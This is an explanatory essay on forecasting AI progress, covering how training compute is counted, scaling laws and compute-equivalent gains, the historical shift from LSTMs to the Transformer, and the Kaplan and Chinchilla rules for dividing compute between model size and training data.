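# Forecasting architectures beyond the Transformer, and why algorithmic progress is harder to quantify than compute

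## What can be counted and what must be inferred

Most leading language models use the Transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, or a close relative of it. Researchers have since proposed many rivals, so anyone forecasting AI several years ahead has to assume either that the Transformer will stay or that another design will replace it and improve models by some amount at some date. The forecaster also has to allow for the smaller improvements that laboratories constantly make to training methods and data. Algorithmic progress is the usual name for all these improvements, and it means any reduction in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance.

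Models also improve because developers use more computation on them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, observe that the growth in computation is fairly easy to measure, but researchers still don't clearly understand which new methods brought which gains, how large the gains were, and whether they persist at larger scales.

### Architecture, loss and scaling laws

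A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations that use millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are learned during training. The architecture is the pattern of those operations. Before the Transformer, the leading language models were recurrent networks, especially the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one step at a time and carries a summary forward. A Transformer uses attention, an operation that directly compares each position in the text with other positions. A developer can change the training text or the procedure for adjusting the parameters without changing the architecture.

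Training begins with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts its parameters after each batch of errors. The loss measures these errors as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Researchers often quote the perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss, or 8 in this example. Lower is better for both.

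Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He notes that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, the later stages in which developers use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach the model to write code, solve scientific problems or behave as an assistant.

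Loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and the unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this relation, usually a power law of the form

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

where C is training compute and E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues take E to be 1.9 in their own fits. The rest, a·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The scaling exponent α sets how fast it falls: with α = 0.08, ten times the compute leaves about 83% of the reducible loss, and with α = 0.10 about 79%. On a chart with logarithmic axes the reducible loss is a straight line, and a larger exponent makes the line steeper.

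Scaling laws are useful because a developer can train a few small models, fit a line to their losses and predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. But a scaling law is an empirical fit, and each combination of architecture, data and training procedure has its own.

### Counting compute

The compute of a training run is the product of four numbers: the number of chips, each chip's peak operations per second, the fraction of that peak the run achieved (the utilisation), and the run's length in seconds. The research group Epoch AI gives an example with Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second. A hundred H100s running for two months at 30% utilisation perform a little over 10^23 operations. A thousand would perform on the order of 10^24, roughly the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

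Chips and hours are physical quantities that somebody has to pay for. As a result, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a study of compute as a basis for regulation, notes that a developer can estimate a model's compute before training it and calculate it before releasing it. It adds that outside parties such as cloud providers can verify the figure without disclosing proprietary details, and that compute is proportional to what the developer spends on computing resources.

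Large amounts of compute also take a long time to assemble, which makes compute easier to forecast. Using spending figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated almost no delay for a company renting up to about $30 million of chips, half a year for one buying up to $1 billion of them, and one to two years for a $3 billion data centre. A $300 billion investment would require new chip factories, which take four to five years each to build. On these estimates, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The delays can shrink, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Still, much of the compute of the next few years will come from sites and factories that companies must already have planned, and forecasters have no comparable list of upcoming algorithmic ideas.

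As of 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the rate was about sixfold. There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Total capacity, as opposed to new additions, rose 2.6-fold over one year, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The record for the largest single data centre has climbed faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count.

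Individual training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, because a laboratory can devote a larger share of its chips to one model. Using data to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest run it knew of then was xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5×10^26 FLOP.

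Even chip sales, which can be counted in principle, are known only approximately. Chip makers seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them for its *AI Chip Sales* database from reported revenue, prices and analysts' estimates. It then converts the totals into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. In most of the database's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower, and some intervals are narrower. For the last quarter of 2023, Epoch AI put sales of Nvidia's H100 and H200 at about 422,000, with a range from 356,000 to 501,000. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in early 2024, the range was 6,250 to 25,000, with a note advising readers not to take it too literally. Chips running real workloads also fall short of their specified peak speeds by varying amounts.

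Less is known about who used the chips and for what. An author at Epoch AI admits to having no great estimate of the compute that each of the five best-supplied frontier developers uses, and works partly from OpenAI's disclosure of its data centres' electrical capacity. The compute behind a single closed model is even harder to estimate. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. According to a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with far less. He added that laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

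In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that, because the claim covers only "most" models, the very largest Claude models could have used more. So even after the disclosure, outsiders have an upper bound for most of the models but no figure for any particular one.

Errors in compute estimates also distort estimates of algorithmic progress, because analysts usually infer that progress as a remainder. They observe how much better models became, subtract the improvement that the extra compute would have produced, and credit the rest to better methods. If a model reached its performance with 10^25 FLOP but an analyst believed it used 10^26, the analyst would understate the efficiency of its methods tenfold.

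### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure how much better a new method is by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the older method's compute would have to grow to match the newer method's performance. Gundlach and colleagues take this idea from earlier work and extend it from a single number to a function of compute. If f(C) is the gain at compute C, a model trained by the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as one trained by the old method with compute C. For example, if f(10^24) = 10, the new method needs only 10^23 FLOP to match an old-method run of 10^24 FLOP.

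The definition requires a reference algorithm, the older method that supplies the comparison, and some measure of equal performance. With loss as the measure and a scaling law for each method, f follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose that both methods approach the same irreducible loss, that the old one has reducible loss a·C^(−α), and that the new one has b·C^(−β). Write C′ for the compute at which the new method matches the old. Then

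b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

and solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

Since f(C) is C divided by C′,

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

When the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is scale-invariant, meaning it is the same at every scale. On the logarithmic chart, the two methods are parallel lines. When β is larger than α, the lines diverge and the gain grows with compute. Such a gain is scale-dependent, and a figure for it means little without the compute at which it was measured. Gundlach and colleagues find that a change to the balance between model size and data can also make a gain scale-dependent.

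A hypothetical example shows how much the exponents matter. Suppose the old method has α = 0.08, the new one has β = 0.10, and the gain is threefold in an experiment at 10^18 FLOP, a small budget by present standards. The power of C in the formula is then 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.2, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The gain grows to about 12-fold at 10^21 FLOP and 48-fold at 10^24. The table repeats the calculation for two slightly different values of β, with the gain at 10^18 FLOP still threefold.

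| β of the new method (invented) | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 10^21 FLOP | Gain at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 3 | 6.5 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.11 | 3 | 20 | 130 |

An error of 0.01 in one exponent thus moves the forecast at 10^24 FLOP by a factor of about three in either direction. Small experiments can easily produce an error of that size. Over a hundredfold range of compute, a method with β = 0.09 keeps 66% of its reducible loss and one with β = 0.10 keeps 63%. If the irreducible loss is 1.9 and the reducible loss starts at 1.0, the total loss ends at 2.56 for the first method and 2.53 for the second. The researcher has to distinguish these two totals and subtract the right irreducible loss before extrapolating over another six powers of ten.

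The same invented lines cross at about 4×10^15 FLOP. Below that point the new method is worse than the old one, so a laboratory that tested it only there would reject a design that is worth a factor of 48 at 10^24 FLOP.

A related term, effective compute, is the compute that the old method would have needed to produce the model in question. An Epoch AI newsletter essay defines it as the efficiency gain multiplied by the actual training compute. With a scale-invariant gain of threefold, 10^24 FLOP of training compute becomes 3×10^24 FLOP of effective compute. With a scale-dependent gain, the result depends on whether C is the compute used by the old method or the new one. The 12-fold gain in the example applies when the old method uses 10^21 FLOP. If the new method uses 10^21 FLOP, the old method would need about 2.2×10^22 FLOP to match the resulting model, which is a 22-fold gain.

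Scale dependence also makes it harder to separate progress in methods from growth in compute. Suppose that in the example nobody invents anything further, and that the scale at which analysts compare the two methods rises fivefold a year, roughly the recent pace of frontier training runs. The measured gain over the old method then rises by 38% a year. An analyst who used the new method as the baseline would find no progress over the same years. Gundlach and colleagues make this point about the historical record, where progress can look exponential or be zero depending on the baseline. Their experiments suggest that much of the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers depended on scale.

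### Capability in place of loss

Loss is a limited way to judge whether two models perform equally well. Outsiders cannot compare loss figures from laboratories that test on different texts or split text into different pieces, and most laboratories do not publish their loss. Pretraining loss also does not reflect some of the improvements from post-training. Analysts who want to compare many published models therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is informative only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%.

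Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the index assigns each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

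A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores change with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark results, and returns a range of plausible values for each.

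The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *FAQ* warns that a value means nothing by itself. In theory, a ten-point step should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, and argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number is a simplification, and that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it more broadly.

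The objection applies most to claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down, because these depend on the spacing of the scale. It applies less to the claim that two models are about equally capable, which is all that a compute-equivalent gain requires. Analysts can therefore combine the index with estimates of training compute to get another estimate of the remainder they call algorithmic progress. This estimate includes at least some of the gains from post-training. It also includes gains from better data, which is why Epoch AI's essay prefers the term "software progress".

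### Three different questions

People who ask how fast algorithms are improving may mean any of three questions, and evidence that answers one can be useless for another.

The total rate of algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year, from all causes together. An analyst can estimate it without knowing the causes, by fitting a trend to the compute, performance and release dates of past models. Good data are scarce, so the estimates vary widely, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year in Epoch AI's survey of the literature. Compute also grew as methods improved, so the trend may partly reflect increasing scale. If so, it would weaken once compute stopped growing, even if researchers went on working as before.

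A developer choosing a design for the next large model only needs to know how much a known candidate will gain at a scale where nobody has trained it. The developer can estimate this experimentally by training the candidate and a Transformer at several small sizes, fitting a line to each and extending both lines. This gives f(C) for one pair of methods, but the result is sensitive to the exponents, as the invented example shows. It also depends on how well the developer tuned the Transformer, because a poorly tuned one makes any candidate look good.

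Forecasting a breakthrough that nobody has yet described means estimating a date or a probability, whereas the answers to the other two questions are factors. Forecasters have no candidate to train and no trend to extrapolate. They can count how often such breakthroughs occurred in the past, but the count is small and depends on what qualifies. Knowing the total yearly rate of progress helps little in predicting the date. Methods could improve threefold a year for a decade through cleaner data and better post-training while the Transformer stayed in place, so even a correct forecast of that rate would not show when a successor would arrive.

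## From recurrent networks to the Transformer

The LSTM was still the standard network for language at the start of 2017, but by the end of 2018 the Transformer had displaced it in machine translation. Several research groups compared older and newer designs during those two years, and their papers show what a forecaster could have known at the time.

### How an LSTM carries a state through a text

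An LSTM processes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After token number t it holds two lists of numbers: the cell state c_t, which is its memory, and the output h_t. To process a token, it combines the numbers that represent the token with its previous output h_(t−1), and from these it computes four new lists. Three of them are gates, with entries between 0 and 1: the forget gate f_t, the input gate i_t and the output gate o_t. The fourth, j_t, holds candidate new content. The network then updates its memory and its output:

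c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · j_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The multiplication is entry by entry, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The forget gate sets how much old memory is kept, the input gate sets how much new content is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory reaches the output. A final layer turns h_t into probabilities for the next token.

Old information fades in this design. If a forget gate stays at 0.95, then after 100 tokens only 0.95^100 of an entry remains, or about 0.6%. At 0.99, about 37% remains. Training can push a gate close to 1 for content the model will need later. But the cell state has a fixed size, so a long text has to fit into the same few hundred or thousand numbers as a short one. Training also gets harder with distance, because the correction for an error at token 500 has to pass back through hundreds of steps to reach what the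 network did at token 20.

The design also slows training. The calculation at step t needs h_(t−1), so a chip can't start on the hundredth token until the ninety-ninth is finished. The whole text is available from the start of training, so the data doesn't require this wait. Developers can keep a chip busier by processing many texts in parallel. But *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, pointed out that memory limits how many long texts fit on a chip at once.

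### Attention as an addition to recurrent networks

The first neural translation systems had two parts, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. The encoder passed the decoder a single list of numbers, which was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that this list was a bottleneck and let the decoder search the source sentence for the parts it needed.

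With attention of this kind, the encoder keeps its output for every source word. Before the decoder writes a word, it scores each output for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the outputs. The search is "soft" in that every source word gets some weight, so ordinary training can adjust the weights gradually. The resulting system translated from English to French about as well as the best phrase-based statistical system of the time.

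Attention gave the decoder direct access to distant source words, but the encoder and decoder were still recurrent, so each step could not start until the previous one had finished. Baidu, Google and Systran soon built large translation systems on recurrent networks with attention. Google's version, GNMT, had eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, according to *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018).

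Other researchers were already trying to avoid processing words one at a time. ByteNet (2016) and ConvS2S (2017) replaced recurrence with convolutions, which combine each position with a fixed number of neighbours and can do so at all positions at once. ConvS2S translated better than earlier recurrent systems and trained faster. Its weakness was in relating distant words, because a signal between them had to pass through many layers.

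### What the Transformer removed and kept

Vaswani and colleagues removed both recurrence and convolution, and used attention to connect the positions within a text as well as to connect the translation with its source. The formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) · V

For every position, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers, by multiplying the position's current representation by learned matrices. Q, K and V stack these lists for all positions. QKᵀ multiplies every query with every key and gives one score for each pair of positions. The softmax exponentiates a position's scaled scores and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position's new representation is the weighted average of all the values.

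The divisor √d_k, where d_k is the length of a query, keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key of length 64 has a standard deviation of 8. Scores that large would put nearly all the weight on one position and leave almost no training signal for adjusting the others.

Each layer of the standard model ran eight such operations, called heads, in parallel so that different heads could learn to track different relations between words. A version with one head scored 0.9 points lower on the development set. When the decoder predicts a word, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight. The mask allows parallel training on text because the network can predict all positions at once without access to the answers. A trained model still has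 to generate new text one token at a time.

The Transformer inherited much of the rest of its design, including the encoder and decoder, the attention between them, and the feed-forward layers that process each position separately. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, came from image recognition, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, dated from 2016. Earlier models had also used attention without recurrence for a few smaller tasks. Because attention by itself ignores word order, the designers added a pattern of sine and cosine values that marks each position.

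The paper compares the cost of the designs for a text of n tokens and a representation of d numbers per token.

| Type of layer | Operations per layer | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² · d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n · d² | grows with n | grows with n |
| Convolutional, width k | k · n · d² | constant | grows with log n at best |

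Self-attention, meaning attention within one text, needs fewer operations than recurrence as long as the number of tokens, n, is smaller than the width of the model's vectors, d. With d = 512, the size of the standard model, a 50-token sentence takes about 1.3 million operations per layer with self-attention and 13 million with recurrence, ignoring constant factors. The two are equal at 512 tokens. At 5,000 tokens self-attention takes about ten times as many operations as recurrence, because doubling the text's length quadruples the operations for self-attention but only doubles them for recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested restricting attention to nearby positions for very long texts.

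### The results of June 2017

The main tests were two standard translation tasks, scored in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a machine's output matches human translations. The large Transformer scored 28.4 on English to German. The best earlier result was 26.36, from an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. The large Transformer scored 41.8 on English to French according to the abstract and the results table, although the body of the paper gives 41.0. The best earlier single model scored 40.56 and the best ensemble 41.29.

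Training took little compute. The standard model trained for 12 hours on eight Nvidia P100 chips and the large one for three and a half days, using an estimated 3.3×10^18 and 2.3×10^19 FLOP. For GNMT, the paper lists 2.3×10^19 FLOP for German and 1.4×10^20 for French, and for GNMT ensembles, 1.8×10^20 and 1.1×10^21. Even the standard Transformer beat every earlier model and ensemble on German, with a score of 27.3, but on French, where the training set was eight times larger, it scored only 38.1 and lost to every rival with a listed score.

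Vaswani and colleagues estimated these compute figures by assuming a fixed speed for each type of chip, whichever network was running on it. If a recurrent network left its chips idle for part of the time, the estimate counted that time as computation too. The figures therefore reflect both the efficiency of the method and how well it suited the hardware.

"Attention Is All You Need" contains one hint that the Transformer would be useful beyond translation. A four-layer version with little tuning scored 91.3 at analysing the grammar of English sentences, close to the 91.7 of the best comparable system. The paper reports no test of language modelling, the task on which later chatbots depend.

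### Reasons for doubt

A month later, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) gave forecasters good reason to distrust any claim that a new design had beaten the LSTM. It re-tested two recent recurrent designs that had reportedly done so, the Recurrent Highway Network and one called NAS, which came from an automated search over thousands of candidates. The researchers gave the LSTM and both newer designs the same parameter budget, and an automatic tuner ran up to thousands of trials to choose settings such as the learning rate.

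On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, the published perplexities were 65.4 for the highway network and 62.4 for the larger NAS model. After tuning, with 24 million parameters each, the highway network reached 62.2, NAS 59.7 and the plain LSTM 58.3. Melis and colleagues judged a gap of 1.0 to be statistically robust, so the LSTM, the older design, performed best. Its lead was larger on a second small dataset, and the three models were nearly equal on a third. An LSTM of the same size had scored 78.4 in 2014. Most of the 20-point improvement came from tuning and from better ways of preventing the model from memorising its training text, with only minor changes to the network.

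The study showed that published gains over the LSTM could vanish once somebody tuned the LSTM properly. It did not include a Transformer, and its datasets were tiny by later standards.

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which gave a different reason to expect little from architecture. They used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how error falls as the training set grows. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of a dataset, searched for the best model size at each step, and fitted a power law to the results. For word-level language models the exponent was about −0.066, so ten times the data reduced the loss by about 14%. Two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and highway networks all had nearly the same exponent, although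 an appendix gives −0.070 for the highway networks. In speech recognition, two quite different architectures had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

On this evidence, a better architecture moves the line down without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and expect the same relative advantage on large ones. They also wrote that advances in architecture often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and recommended more data and computation as the lower-risk investment. However, the study plotted its curves against data rather than compute, and it compared recurrent networks with one another but not with a Transformer.

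The most direct challenge came in April 2018, in a Google paper co-written by two of the Transformer's inventors. Chen and colleagues suspected that part of the Transformer's success was due to the training techniques that had arrived with it. They built a recurrent model, RNMT+, that used several of these techniques, with multiple attention heads and layer normalisation. They trained it with label smoothing, which discourages a model from putting too much probability on a single answer, and had all the chips update the model in step. They also rearranged the LSTM layers of the encoder.

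RNMT+ beat the large Transformer on both tasks, scoring 41.00 to 40.73 on French and 28.49 to 27.94 on German. GNMT scored 38.95 and 24.67. (The Transformer's scores are lower than in 2017 because the team averaged scores over many versions of each model and left out some processing of the output.) When the researchers removed one technique at a time from the French models, removing multiple attention heads lowered the recurrent model's score by 0.6 points and the Transformer's by 0.9. Neither model trained stably without layer normalisation. The techniques thus worked in both architectures, so it was unfair to compare the Transformer with an older network that lacked them.

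They also mixed the two designs. A Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12 on French, while the reverse combination scored 39.92. The best hybrid scored 41.67. A forecaster reading these results in 2018 might reasonably have expected hybrids to prevail.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over each recurrent system. The estimate is a lower bound for GNMT, which scored lower than the Transformer, and an upper bound for RNMT+, which scored slightly higher.

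| Transformer | Older method | Task | Measure of compute | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GNMT, single model | German | Chip time × assumed speed | at least 7 |
| Large | GNMT, single model | French | Chip time × assumed speed | at least 6 |
| Standard | GNMT, ensemble | German | Chip time × assumed speed | at least 55 |
| Large | RNMT+ | French | Chip-hours | at most 2 |
| Large | RNMT+ | French | Arithmetic operations | at most 0.9 |

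The last two rows differ because RNMT+ needed slightly fewer operations per sentence than the large Transformer (28.1 billion against 31.2 billion for a forward pass) but processed only 30 sentences a second on each chip, against 50. Each chip therefore did little more than half as much arithmetic per second. Chen and colleagues compensated by using 32 chips instead of the Transformer's 16, and both models finished training on French in about five days.

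Within a year of the Transformer's publication, a forecaster could have defended an estimate of a 55-fold gain or of roughly no gain. These estimates differed mostly because they used different reference algorithms, and partly because they counted compute differently.

Developers adopted the Transformer before the question was settled. Virtually every system in the 2018 round of WMT, the main annual translation competition, used it, according to the review *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019). A plausible reason is that it gave equal quality for half the chip-hours. Developers could also reduce the chip-hours further. Facebook trained its late entry, which ranked first in English-to-German translation, with less precise numbers, making training nearly five times as fast on a single eight-chip machine.

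### Early and late positions in the text

Translation was a poor test of how the two designs handle distance between words. Hestness and colleagues used a standard set of news sentences that averaged 27 tokens in German and 25 in English. An LSTM can retain information across 25 tokens fairly well, especially with attention to the source sentence.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes on much longer stretches of text. They trained both on the same collection of web pages, with a context of 1,024 tokens, and recorded the loss separately for different positions in the context. The LSTMs predicted as well as Transformers with the same number of parameters near the start of the context, but worse at later positions.

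This fits how each architecture uses earlier text. At the tenth token there is little earlier text, and a recurrent network's fixed-size memory holds it easily. At the thousandth, the next token may depend on a name or phrase from hundreds of tokens back, which a Transformer can reach in one step. For a Transformer of a given size, the loss kept falling as a power law in token position, so additional context kept helping somewhat. Positions after the 512th get half the weight in the average loss over a 1,024-token context, but a benchmark of short sentences has no such positions.

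The same paper found that most other design choices hardly mattered. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of a Transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. (The paper's best-known result, a rule for how large a model to train on a given compute budget, later needed correction.) The move away from recurrence was unusual among architectural changes, and experience with ordinary changes was a poor guide to how much it would help.

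Kaplan and colleagues matched LSTMs and Transformers by parameters, not compute, so the comparison does not give a compute-equivalent gain. The choice of measure can change which architecture performs better. In their tests, recurrent Transformers, which reuse the same parameters several times, did slightly better than standard Transformers for a given number of parameters but slightly worse for a given amount of compute.

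### Hardware that favours parallel work

A chip like the P100 performs thousands of simple operations at once and is most efficient when multiplying large matrices. Self-attention consists mostly of such multiplications, and the designers chose it partly for that reason. Vaswani and colleagues noted that the older way of scoring relevance, in which a small network compares each pair of positions, has similar theoretical complexity. They preferred to multiply queries and keys because highly optimised matrix multiplication code made this much faster in practice.

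In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the history of neural networks. Most components of deep networks existed by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying matrices, and the networks did not gain wide acceptance until researchers repurposed graphics chips from video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

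Her example of a loser is the capsule network, an image recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. Such disadvantages tend to persist because a new generation of chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers build for the networks that customers already use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the argument to Transformers and warns that hardware optimised for them could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion.

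The evidence on recurrent networks only partly supports the hardware explanation. RNMT+ had low throughput on each chip, as we would expect if hardware held recurrent networks back, and this disadvantage would disappear on a machine that ran recurrent steps as efficiently as matrix multiplications. The LSTM's weakness at late positions would remain, because it appeared when trained models were compared by their loss, not their training speed. Hooker herself notes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

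### What a forecaster could have known in 2017

In 2017, a forecaster could have correctly concluded that recurrence was vulnerable, because its lack of parallelism was a publicly known problem. ByteNet and ConvS2S were designed to reduce sequential computation, and Hestness and colleagues complained that their longest training runs took six weeks and called for more parallelism. Knowing about the problem may not have been enough to predict the Transformer, however.

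But a forecaster who relied on parallelism would probably have backed convolutions, because the leading parallel design before June 2017 was ConvS2S. When Chen and colleagues trained ConvS2S on French, it took 438 hours and scored more than a point lower than the large Transformer, which took 120 hours on half as many chips. Parallelism is also little help in predicting the loss that a given number of operations will achieve. It increases the compute available for training by letting a developer use more chips and keep them busier. The clue to the Transformer's separate advantage at late positions was the length of the path between two positions, which was also in the 2017 paper's comparison of costs. A careful reader could have guessed from that comparison that the Transformer's lead would be larger on long texts, but could not have used it to calculate how much larger.

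Vaswani and colleagues wrote that they were excited about the future of attention-based models and planned to try them on images, audio and video, but they did not estimate how the Transformer's advantage would change with scale. In April 2018, Chen and colleagues still listed as an open question how well each architecture's learned representations would transfer to other tasks. Hestness and colleagues came closest to a quantitative forecast among these papers when they predicted that relative advantages would stay constant as datasets grew. That prediction seems to have been wrong for the step from LSTMs to Transformers, since Gundlach and colleagues later measured a gain that widened from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they lowered the target loss.

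Smaller training runs could also have revealed the size of the gain. The models in that later experiment had at most 29 million parameters, fewer than half as many as the standard Transformer of 2017. A well-funded laboratory could have run a similar experiment at the time, with tuned versions of both designs and long texts. The comparisons from 2017 and 2018 described above instead used short sentences or small datasets, measured data rather than compute, or left the Transformer out. Even with the right experiment, the forecaster would have had to extend both fitted lines over several powers of ten.

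## A correction to how large models should be

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed the architecture. In 2022 researchers reported another large gain that came from dividing the compute budget differently between model size and the amount of training text, with no change to the architecture.

Size and text compete for the same budget because the compute of a training run is roughly

C ≈ 6·N·D

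where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training works out the adjustments. If C is fixed, a developer who doubles the model has to halve the text. A model that is too small cannot capture everything in its text, and one that is too large sees too little text to set its parameters well. An allocation rule is a formula for the best size in between.

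### Two allocation rules

Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, based their rule on Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) argued that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. It concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

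In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters for every token. Kaplan and McCandlish co-wrote the paper. Google's DeepMind followed with Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and MT-NLG reached 530 billion. The amount of training text hardly changed, with GPT-3 and Gopher each trained on 300 billion tokens and MT-NLG on 270 billion.

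In March 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported a different rule. The DeepMind team had trained over 400 Transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best size by three methods. One was to find which of their training runs had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine budgets, train models of many sizes on each, and locate the bottom of the resulting U-shaped curve. They also fitted a formula to all the final losses:

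L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss from limited size and the third is the loss from limited text. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so size and text should grow about equally:

N ∝ C^0.5 and D ∝ C^0.5

The projected best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives a simple version of the rule, N = √(C/120).

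The Kaplan rule also needs a constant to give actual model sizes. At the batch size Kaplan and colleagues recommended, it becomes N = 1.3×10^9 · (C / 1.73×10^20)^0.73. The table applies both rules to a moderate compute budget and to Gopher's.

| Compute (FLOP) | Allocation | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Kaplan rule | 4.7 billion | 36 billion | 8 |
| 10^21 | Chinchilla rule | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 20 |
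| 5.76×10^23 | Kaplan rule | 485 billion | 200 billion | 0.4 |
| 5.76×10^23 | Gopher as built | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| 5.76×10^23 | Chinchilla rule | 69 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

At a budget of roughly 1.2×10^20 FLOP, the two rules give the same model size, about a billion parameters, which is near the top of the range that Kaplan and colleagues trained. At Gopher's budget, about 4,800 times larger, the rules give sizes that differ sevenfold.

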